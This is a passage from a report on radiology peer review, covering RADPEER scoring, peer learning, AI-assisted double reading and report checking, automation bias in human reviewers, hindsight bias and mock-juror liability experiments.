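A radiologist who re-reads a scan sees the same image as the first reader, whereas a chart reviewer sees only what staff wrote down. This makes radiology unusually well suited to peer review, although a second reader can also be wrong. The best check on a reading is the patient's eventual diagnosis. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, following up every patient would cost too much, so radiologists came to accept agreement between readers as a substitute.

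### RADPEER scores

*Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* (Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues) calls RADPEER the leading method of radiology peer review in the United States. The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced it in 2002 and designed it to fit into routine work. Radiologists interpreting a new scan often look at an earlier one of the same body part, and under RADPEER they also score the earlier report. The scale below comes from the ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ*, and the examples of missed findings come from *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024).

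| Score | Meaning | (a) Unlikely to matter clinically | (b) Likely to matter clinically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees | – | – |
| 2 | Understandable miss | Small pancreatic cyst | Subtle liver mass |
| 3 | Radiologists should get this right most of the time | Fluid around the lung | Appendicitis |

Scores of 2b, 3a and 3b first go to a chair or committee within the radiologist's own practice. The ACR sets no minimum number of reviews and no benchmark for an acceptable score.

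Radiologists agree poorly on these scores. The trade publication Health Imaging describes a test in which 21 specialists scored the same 25 cases from the University of Washington. Their kappa was 0.11, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two grades. All 25 cases contained a discrepancy, so the test measured whether radiologists agree on the grade of an error, which is what would count against a colleague, and not whether they can spot one.

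Reviewers may also be lenient with colleagues. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) found significant errors in 3% to 4% of studies, up to ten times the rate reported by internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews itself, so it has an interest in this result. vRad, a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, advertises 1.3 major misses per 1,000 readings, compared with the foundation's 30 to 40 significant errors per 1,000. A gap this wide probably comes more from how each organisation looks for errors and what it counts as one than from how well the radiologists read.

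### Peer learning

Many departments have stopped scoring. In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases, colleagues discuss them, and nobody calculates an error rate for an individual.

*Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the move to peer learning at a Philadelphia hospital network with about 25 radiologists. In 2018, the radiologists picked cases at random for review and scored them on a scale based on RADPEER. They found five significant discrepancies that year. In 2019, the network asked them to submit any case in which they noticed a discrepancy, as well as "great calls", in which a colleague had spotted something difficult. They submitted 416 cases.

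The rise from 5 to 416 overstates the improvement because the first figure covers only significant errors, while the second includes minor ones and 146 great calls. Still, the radiologists now had 270 learning opportunities to discuss, 187 of them involving something a colleague had missed. Of the 22 radiologists surveyed, 17 said peer learning gave them more opportunity to learn.

Some of them worried that managers would use the new data to judge them. The department chair promised not to, and Lee and colleagues think this promise was critical to the programme's acceptance. The fear is reasonable. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that scoring led radiologists to under-report errors and very rarely identified a poor performer. The ACR announced that RADPEER QI, which combines peer review with peer learning, would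 replace RADPEER in summer 2026.

Peer learning leaves a gap in the routine monitoring (OPPE) that US accreditation requires. The Philadelphia department meets the requirement by recording that radiologists submit cases and attend conferences. Lee and colleagues suggest that departments could add figures such as how quickly each radiologist finishes reports, but neither these figures nor the participation records measure how accurately a radiologist reads.

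### Machine double reading

In double reading, a second radiologist interprets an image that a colleague has already read. In machine double reading, software does most of this work after the first radiologist has signed the report. One program estimates the probability that the image shows each abnormality on a fixed list. Another extracts the abnormalities that the radiologist mentioned in the report. If the image program finds an abnormality that the report does not mention, a person reviews the case.

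Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs to detect clinically relevant missed*, tested commercial AI software on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. The radiologist had reported one X-ray, from a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer, as normal. The software marked a spot in the right lung that turned out to be a metastasis.

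Such finds were rare:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 25,104 |
| Image and report did not match | 5,289 |
| External radiologist judged that the report missed something relevant | 47 |
| Hospital's own radiologist confirmed it | 35 |

The software therefore produced about 151 mismatches for each confirmed miss. Of the 35 misses, 25 were lung nodules, six were small pneumothoraces (air that has leaked around the lung) and four were consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material).

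One radiologist, employed by the vendor, Oxipit, as part of its service, sorted all 5,289 cases in under five hours, at about three seconds each, because most of the mismatches were obviously false. That is less than nine minutes of sorting per confirmed miss, which seems efficient, but a hospital that bought the software without the service would have to do the sorting itself.

The true number of misses could be well above 35. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases the external radiologist dismissed or re-read the X-rays the software passed. The external radiologist also had no earlier images for comparison. The method cannot detect when a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because the nodule appears in both the image findings and the report.

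### Narrower searches

Searching for one abnormality at a time produces far fewer false alarms. Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes a study in which Sarah Thomas of Duke University and colleagues used 2,573 CT scans of the lung arteries. Doctors order these scans mainly to look for blood clots, but the images also include part of the liver. One program searched the images for suspicious liver lesions larger than a centimetre, and another searched the reports for any mention of one. Radiologists reviewed the 136 mismatches and confirmed 13 missed lesions, or about one for every ten cases reviewed. The researchers estimated that without the software they would have had to review at least 66 scans to find each missed lesion. They did not time the reviews, so the study does not show how many hours the software saved.

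The radiologists in this study agreed closely on whether a lesion was present, with a kappa of 0.91. The contrast with RADPEER's kappa of 0.11 suggests that peer review of images is much more reliable when reviewers judge what the image shows than when they rate how badly a colleague erred.

In a follow-up by Thomas, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues (2025), *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions on chest CT*, readers reviewed every scan that either program had flagged and confirmed 76 breast lesions. The original radiologists had reported only 30 of them. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, researchers searched heart scans for blood clots in the lungs. They confirmed a clot in 12 of 17 mismatches, but in two of those 12 the radiologist had reported the clot and the text program had missed the mention. The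 table also includes a study of emergency CT scans that Topff and colleagues cite.

| Images | Target | Scans | Cases a person reviewed | Confirmed misses | Reviews per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Seven types of finding | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| CT of lung arteries | Liver lesions | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 10 |
| Chest CT | Breast lesions | 3,541 | 262 | 46 | 6 |
| Heart CT | Lung clots | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
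| Emergency CT | Lung nodules over 6 mm | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the programs. CT shows more than an X-ray does, and Topff and colleagues counted a miss only if it could harm the patient. A low number of reviews per miss may also just reflect a high threshold.

The share of flags that radiologists confirm varies by condition, even when the software comes from one supplier. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists using positive predictive*, a study at one NHS trust in Britain, two lead radiologists confirmed 46% of the flags for emphysema, 9% of those for lung nodules and 6% of those for rib fractures. The conditions with the highest share of confirmed flags are not always the most important to catch, because an unreported nodule may be an early cancer, while an unreported rib fracture or patch of emphysema will often make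 no difference to the patient.

Hospitals could instead ask a second person to read every image. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for detection of intracranial* allows a rough comparison, because two radiologists and three programs all examined 3,902 scans for bleeding in the brain. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist caught 16 of them but missed the other eight. Software can therefore help even where hospitals already use two readers, but it took three programs to find those eight.

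### Checking the report with a language model

A language model can check a report for mistakes without the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, ran the largest test of this, on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists found that 4.6% contained an internal error, such as "left" for "right", centimetres for millimetres, or a conclusion that contradicted the description above it. Qwen3 caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct, leaving roughly 490 false alarms. Checking each report cost less than half a cent.

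The model did worse on contradictions and omissions than on slips such as a wrong unit. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) traced many false alarms to two trivial causes: differences between a report's header and body, such as mismatched dates, and word-for-word comparison of sentences. The researchers removed the headers and had the model recheck each suspected contradiction against the whole report.

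These checks are cheap and accurate enough to be useful, but they test only whether a report is consistent with itself. The report on the patient with ovarian cancer would have passed because it called the X-ray normal throughout.

Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, combined the two approaches. An image program scored each X-ray for nine abnormalities, and a small language model compared the scores with the report. The wording of reports makes this difficult, since "effusion", "no effusion" and "possible effusion" all contain the same keyword. To check that the model used both sources, the researchers took one report that affirmed a finding and one that did not, and paired each with a high and a low score from other patients. A checker that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. The language model was right on 98.5%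 of pairs, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keyword rules.

The researchers created these mismatches, so the result shows that the model understood the wording, not that its flags would expose real errors. The model could still help sort flagged reports. The software in the Dutch study read reports by fixed rules, and vague phrases such as "known extensive disease" triggered some of its flags. In a sample of the flagged reports, 17.8% contained vague wording. Even if a language model had dismissed all such reports without losing a real miss, about 124 mismatches would have remained for each confirmed miss. Most of the improvement would have to come from better reading of the images.

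General-purpose models that read images directly are not yet good at second reading. In *RADAR*, Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) gave three models abdominal CT scans, trainees' preliminary reports and proposed corrections. The models had to judge whether the scan supported each correction and how much the error mattered. On 153 real corrections, taken from senior radiologists' revisions, the best score for severity was 65%, while a program that called every error negligible would have scored 76%. The best score for whether the scan supported the correction was 80%, while a program that accepted every correction would have scored 86%. All three models now have successors, and a single radiologist set the reference standard. But the external radiologist in the Dutch study had to judge severity 5,289 times, and these results don't suggest that a model could have done that work.

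### Judging one radiologist

Random sampling finds few errors, but every report has the same chance of selection, so the results can in principle give a fair estimate of each radiologist's error rate. Random sampling can also reveal errors that nobody has written a program to find, and overcalls, where a radiologist reports something that isn't there, whereas the Dutch software checked only for omissions.

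In practice, the samples are too small to show which radiologists are unsafe, with only five significant discrepancies a year in a group of 25. Health Imaging reports on a larger programme that re-read more than 9,000 reports and found significant discrepancies in 176, from 139 radiologists. The researchers concluded that such errors come from a broad range of readers rather than a few poor performers. They may be right, but with little more than one error per radiologist, the programme could hardly have identified a poor performer.

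A targeted search finds more errors, but the number it finds for each radiologist depends on how thoroughly it covers that person's work. The Dutch software could not analyse X-rays taken at the bedside, so a radiologist who read mostly those would have looked almost faultless. It would have raised extra flags for a radiologist who wrote brief reports. Peer learning has the same weakness, because colleagues choose which cases to submit.

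Even when all X-rays are searched equally for misses, a fair comparison of miss rates has to account for how many nodules there were to find. The cancer centre's radiologists had a confirmed miss on 0.26% of X-rays and the general hospital's on 0.11%, but nodules were far more common among the cancer centre's patients. Of all the nodules that the radiologists reported or the review later found, the cancer centre missed 1.5% (10 of 682) and the general hospital 2.6% (15 of 567). The numbers are too small to tell which group read better, but comparing two doctors by misses per X-ray could make the more careful one look worse.

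To calculate fair rates for individual radiologists, a hospital would have to run the same software at the same threshold on all of each radiologist's eligible images. It would also have to count the abnormalities present and, as with charts, re-read a random sample of the unflagged images.

A department would still have to decide whether each miss was understandable, which is the difference between a RADPEER 2 and a 3. Machine double reading may make this harder. Thomas and colleagues point out that software searches without information about who read the scan, which could remove some bias towards colleagues. But the Dutch software also laid a coloured patch over each suspected abnormality, and a reviewer who has just seen a nodule marked in red will find it hard to imagine overlooking it. The department could instead slip the unmarked image into several colleagues' routine work and count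 how many also miss the nodule.

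## How reviewers respond to a machine's answer

In most of the arrangements described so far, a person makes the final decision but sees the machine's answer first. A physician opens a chart because a model flagged it, or a radiologist looks at an X-ray with a coloured patch over the suspected nodule. Having a person decide protects doctors from the machine's mistakes only if reviewers notice them. Automation bias, the readiness to accept a machine's answer, makes reviewers less likely to do so.

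### What changed when auditors saw a model's verdicts

The closest evidence comes from Headway, a US company with a network of 80,000 mental health providers. Its auditors, all licensed therapists, check providers' notes on new patients against 13 items, such as whether the note covers suicidal thoughts. Providers who fall short are given further education and evaluated again. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,711 notes that ten auditors marked between April and July 2025 with 2,677 notes marked in August and September, after the company had added a language model to the auditors' screens. The auditors now saw the model's pass or fail verdict on each item, with a short reason that cited the note, before giving their own.

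The average pass rate rose by about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.2), but individual changes ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 35. Each of these is almost certainly the change for one auditor on one item, which gives 130 values from ten auditors and 13 items, although the paper sometimes describes them as changes per auditor. One of its charts plots a spread of changes for each auditor, and the confidence interval is much too narrow for ten values that vary so widely. So at least one auditor became 35 points more lenient on a particular item, but none did overall. For an auditor who marked the average number of later notes, about 268, a 35-point shift would have changed about 94 verdicts on that item.

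Pass rates shifted a lot on items where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time, and barely moved on the others. Auditors passed more notes on the items for trauma history, self-harm history and history of harm to others, and fewer on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based.

Some of this may be improvement. Details of a patient's trauma can be scattered through a note, and a model that cites the right sentence can show auditors details they overlooked. That explanation works less well for the treatment plan, because auditors have to judge whether the plan is good, and a quotation helps much less with that judgment.

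Average review time fell 8%, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes, which saves 71 minutes per 100 notes. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated every note as independent. The same ten people marked all the notes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The study had no control group, and the notes or the auditors' instructions could have changed over the same months. Nobody independently re-marked a sample, so McLeod and colleagues cannot say whether the auditors became more or less accurate. The authors include employees of Headway, which has an interest in cheaper audits. Most of the items concern what a note contains, so the study provides little evidence about how a model would influence a committee deciding whether care was acceptable.

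### Experiments with wrong advice

Controlled experiments can distinguish improvement from deference because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. No AI was actually used, the error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

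Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how radiologists respond to real mistakes made by a commercial program. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program and once without. In half of the scans, the program had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, an arterial bulge that can burst.

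In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases. The residents read written reports instead of images, which makes the task closer to chart review. Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer that was either about right or wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

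| Experiment | What the figures measure | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings | 80%, falling to 20% with wrong advice | 82%, falling to 46% |
| Brain aneurysms | Harmless vessels rated "certainly" free of an aneurysm | 63%, falling to 23% | 63%, no change |
| Breast imaging reports | Correct decisions on what to do next | 77%, falling to 45% | 91%, falling to 89% |

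Experience helped in all three experiments, but in the mammogram study it was far from enough. The breast imaging study did not test residents without advice, so its drop from 77% to 45% combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The groups were also small, with three radiologists at each experience level in the aneurysm study and ten residents at each level in the breast imaging study.

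The aneurysm program also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But with the program they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of its 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they read the same vessels unaided. Telling these readers to trust the program less might reduce the benefit as well as the harm.

A missing flag can mislead reviewers too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers working without the software caught 71% of the cancers it had missed, but only 39% when they used it. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. If the same thing happens in chart review, physicians will examine unflagged charts less carefully.

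Neither training nor practice seems to reliably prevent a machine's errors from misleading people. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect, but it did not prevent it.

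In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw a false AI classification of patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, then treated a series of patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for nobody in another, yet most physicians went on believing it worked better for the "sensitive" patients.

### From diagnosis to peer review

The tendency to follow advice probably carries over to peer review, because it does not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A committee member who hears the chair's opinion first faces the same problem. However, a model used by every committee would push them all in the same direction, whereas the influence of chairs varies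 with their habits.

Experience may not protect peer reviewers from a machine's mistakes as it does neuroradiologists. A neuroradiologist has seen thousands of brain scans and often learned later what was really there. A peer reviewer rarely gets such feedback, because no later test shows whether a colleague's decision was reasonable. A senior physician may therefore be very good at diagnosing the patient but have no special ability to tell a valid criticism of the care from a merely plausible one.

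AI advice is also harder to check in peer review than in radiology. A radiologist can look again at a marked vessel, but a reviewer who doubts that "a reasonable physician would have ordered a scan" has to do the whole review to check. Sánchez suggests, though nobody has tested it directly, that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. That would explain why AI has improved cancer screening more clearly than open-ended diagnosis.

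A flag may also influence peer reviewers differently than it influences radiologists. Kim's radiologists agreed that missing an aneurysm is much worse than raising a false alarm, so following a doubtful flag felt like the cautious choice. In peer review, upholding a doubtful flag may harm a colleague, and some reviewers are already lenient with colleagues. Reviewers might therefore be less likely than radiologists to accept a false flag, but too willing to accept a false all-clear. On the other hand, reviewers often know that the patient was harmed, which the radiologists in these experiments did not, and a flag combined with a known bad outcome could be very persuasive.

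### Rejecting sound advice

People also reject advice they should take. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians evidently gained little from a model that outperformed them. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions and never seen the suggestions. The trial did not measure which of these happened. It used only six cases, and its results are compatible with a modest benefit from the model.

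A peer review committee could have the same trouble with a good model, particularly if most of its flags are false and reviewers no longer take them seriously. The aim is therefore for reviewers to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Counting how often they follow it cannot show whether they do this.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Hospitals often test a model by measuring how often reviewers agree with it. This test is circular if the reviewers have seen the model's answer, since they may agree only because they followed it.

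Suppose a reviewer and a model, each working alone, judge the same 100 charts. The reviewer is right on 88, the model is right on 80, and both are wrong on 4. So they agree on 76 charts and disagree on 24. The reviewer is right in 16 of the disagreements and the model in the other 8.

The reviewer now sees the model's answers and adopts them in three-quarters of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. This corrects 6 of the reviewer's mistakes but introduces 12 new ones. The reviewer is right on 82 charts instead of 88, but agreement with the model has risen from 76% to 94%.

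If the model had been the better judge, exactly the same rise in agreement would have accompanied an improvement:

| | Reviewer better than model | Model better than reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right when working alone | 88 | 80 |
| Model right | 80 | 88 |
| Agreement before the reviewer sees the answers | 76 | 76 |
| Reviewer right after seeing the answers | 82 | 86 |
| Agreement after the reviewer sees the answers | 94 | 94 |

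A hospital that knows only the agreement figures cannot tell which column describes it. If it treats the reviewer's final verdicts as correct, it will calculate the model's accuracy as 94% in either case.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions did not work any faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. Models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels. The task was not medical, but the question of whether a treatment plan is good enough also has more than one defensible answer.

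### Contaminated reference standards

The same problem can affect the reference standard that researchers use to test other models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) is a set of questions about patients' charts, with reference answers generated by language models. To validate a sample of the answers, two clinicians read reports from three models before giving their own verdicts. Each clinician agreed more closely with the reference answers (kappa 0.87 and 0.81) than with the other clinician (80% of verdicts, kappa 0.69).

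This may be strong support for the reference answers. If the reference were always right and each clinician independently erred in 10% of cases, each would agree with it 90% of the time, but they would agree with each other only about 81% of the time. However, the same pattern would appear if the reports had pulled both clinicians towards the models' answer. To tell these explanations apart, the clinicians would have had to judge some charts without the reports. The expert check in the San Diego sepsis trial has a similar weakness.

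A reference standard can also share a model's mistakes when no reviewer has seen the model's output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to decide whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect program trained on the labels in a public database. If a knee was wrongly labelled healthy in the database, the program would tend to repeat the mistake. Students would then score a point for following the program and lose one for spotting the arthritis.

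The program's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the database. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the 50 images without seeing the labels or the program's answers, and considered 23 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the program's help raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new standard isn't clearly better than the old one, because its three readers agreed poorly, and 27 images may be too few to show a real benefit. But the program's apparent value depended on who decided the right answers. A hospital would have the same problem if it calibrated a model to its committee's past verdicts and then tested the model against that committee, because any harshness the model had learned would count as accuracy.

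### How a flag makes a miss look obvious

Once a machine has pointed to the right diagnosis, hindsight bias can also make a colleague's miss look worse to a reviewer than it was. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on this bias, in fields from elections to accident investigations. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* applies it to case reviewers, who know the final diagnosis and so overestimate how probable it was at the time.

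*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* tested emergency physicians and general practitioners on four written cases. In three of them, physicians who read that the patient had done badly thought a bad outcome had been more likely, and more of them called the care inadequate. The fourth case, a headache, showed no clear difference, possibly because everyone recognised that its bad outcome was rare.

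Images make this worse because a reviewer can see the missed abnormality once a person, or now software, points it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that when even jurors can see an abnormality that has been pointed out to them, they find it hard to excuse the specialist whose job was to find it.

Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, ran a commercial program on chest X-rays from patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer. One patient, a 62-year-old smoker, had come in short of breath, and the radiologist had reported his X-ray as normal. The program circled an area low in his right lung, where doctors had found an advanced cancer three years and ten months after the X-ray. Anyone who sees the circle and knows the diagnosis will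 wonder how the radiologist missed it.

The same program circled nipples, the edge of a shoulder blade, and blood vessels pointing towards the viewer. It flagged anything that scored above 15 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a circle did not mean that the program was confident. To judge the radiologist fairly, a reviewer would need to see the smoker's X-ray among others with circles around harmless shadows, without knowing which patients had cancer.

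### Blame for overruling a machine

A doctor who had the machine's warning at the time and overruled it is in a different position. In 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how mock jurors would judge such a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the participants were members of the public, not radiologists. In one invented lawsuit a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers changed only what participants learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

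| What jurors learned | Brain bleed (652 jurors) | Lung cancer (682 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Some extra blame for overruling a correct warning is reasonable, because the warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again and is some evidence that the bleed was visible. How much blame is fair depends on how often the program raises false alarms. Dismissing a flag is much easier to excuse when half of the program's flags are wrong than when nearly all of them are right. Jurors in the brain bleed case seemed to take the false alarm rate into account when they learned it, but it made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people often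 assume AI is always right until somebody tells them otherwise.

These results do not apply to flags that a hospital produces afterwards, as it would with most of the tools in this report. The doctor under review never saw such a flag, so could not have ignored it. A committee could easily confuse the two situations, especially if the file records only that "AI detected the abnormality".

Peer reviewers are physicians and may judge differently from jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians to act as court experts in an invented case. They also questioned members of the public in Germany and the United States, repeating a 2020 American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. In the case, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer either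 accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | German physicians | US public | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 6.03 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
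| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 5.31 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 5.79 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, but its other figures show that it means about 6.07.)

In the two middle rows, which are the most interesting for peer review, the patient got the same nonstandard dose and suffered the same harm, yet the physicians rated the decision 0.76 points lower when the doctor had gone against the machine's advice. Again, part of this gap is fair, since advice to use the standard dose gave the doctor a reason to reconsider. But the physicians seem to have given quite a lot of weight to whether the decision matched the machine's advice, and more than the German public did.

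All the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so the physicians did not generally condemn the doctor who rejected the advice. The study used a single case, and its physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of court work.

Colleagues can also think less of a doctor for relying on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a 7-point scale, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician had used it to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician had relied mainly on it. Yet the same clinicians thought AI was useful for making clinical assessments more accurate.

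Participants judged a doctor's skill in one experiment and a decision that had ended in harm in the other. Together, the results suggest that a doctor can lose standing with colleagues either by relying on a machine or by overruling one. This may already affect patients. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's flags for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.

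### Judging before seeing the output

Researchers have tested some remedies for these problems on radiologists, students and mock jurors, but nobody seems to have tested any on a peer review committee.

The simplest approach is for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the machine's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for clinicians who check models that grade medical text. It advises hiding the model's score, the model's confidence and other clinicians' ratings on the first pass. McLeod and colleagues suggest that future studies delay showing the model's verdicts and have each auditor work both with and without them.

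An early verdict would remove the circularity in the worked example, because the hospital would have the 76% agreement as well as the 94%. The hospital could also have an independent panel re-read the charts on which reviewers changed their verdicts, to find out whether the changes were improvements. It remains unclear how much an early verdict protects the final one from the model's influence. Baltay's students had to mark what they saw, decide and rate their confidence before the program's answer appeared, but the experiment did not test showing the answer first. A reviewer who has already committed to a wrong verdict may also defend it against the model's correct answer.

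There is better evidence that reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors and the same invented brain bleed. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that adding the second reading has costs. Two readings will generally take longer than one.

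Headway would have lost little time by having its auditors judge each note before seeing the model's answer, since the model saved them only 71 minutes per 100 notes. This remedy is harder for hospitals that use a model to choose which charts to review, because reviewers already know that the model flagged every chart they receive.

### Blinded samples and planted errors

A flag or alert may prompt reviewers to look for problems. A hospital can hide flags by mixing flagged and unflagged charts and not telling reviewers which is which. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* examines investigations that followed alerts about death rates in English hospitals. In a quarter of the alerts that the regulator pursued, hospitals reported that poor care might have contributed. But nobody examined hospitals without alerts in the same way, so the study could not show whether those hospitals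 had just as many problems.

A hospital needs a sample of unflagged charts to count the errors its screen misses, and it can use the same sample to blind reviewers to which charts were flagged. Mixing 30 unflagged charts with the 93 returns that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged would add about two and a half hours of reading, at five minutes a chart. The physician in the earlier Beth Israel Lahey report read cases blinded in this way, so the method is feasible, but no study has measured how much blinding changes reviewers' verdicts.

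Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend re-reading a random sample of cases on which the clinician and the model agree. In the worked example with the weaker model, the reviewer ends up with 18 mistakes, 16 of them on charts where the two agree. Re-reading only the six remaining disagreements, as many hospitals would, could correct just the other two mistakes.

A hospital could test its reviewers directly by planting errors. It could take old cases in which several physicians had independently found the care sound, remove the names, attach a false criticism and see how often reviewers uphold it. It could also attach a false all-clear to cases with a known mistake. The experiments on wrong advice show that this method can reveal automation bias, but not that it reduces the bias.

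*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI programs that write clinical notes, used a related check. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models rejected some of the suspected errors. The researchers mixed rejected items in with the items they gave to human checkers, who did not know which was which. The checkers agreed with the rejection all 13 times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a checker who wrongly accepted one such item in five would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Also, one of the study's authors did most of the checking.

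The same paper warns against assuming that independent human judgement is correct. It cites a software vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in this result, and some of the additional errors may be false alarms. But if clinicians do overlook many errors, a blinded panel would wrongly count some of a model's correct flags as mistakes. A hospital would then need other reviewers to check the disputed findings against the chart without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

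### Error rates and quoted evidence

The jury experiments are the best evidence for telling people a machine's error rate, but nobody has repeated them with peer reviewers, and the effect on jurors differed a lot between the two cases. For the 72-hour returns, a reviewer's screen could show that about four in five of Claude Sonnet 4's flags were unfounded. This might stop the reviewer from assuming the doctor made a mistake, but it might also lead the reviewer to dismiss correct flags. The hospital would have to measure the rate on its own cases, using reviewers who had not seen the flags.

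Quoted evidence is a limited safeguard. A reviewer can check a quotation against the chart to confirm that a fact is in the record, but the quotation does not show what the model left out or whether the fact justifies the criticism. The Headway tool cited the text of the note for its verdicts, and auditors' pass rates on some items still shifted sharply.

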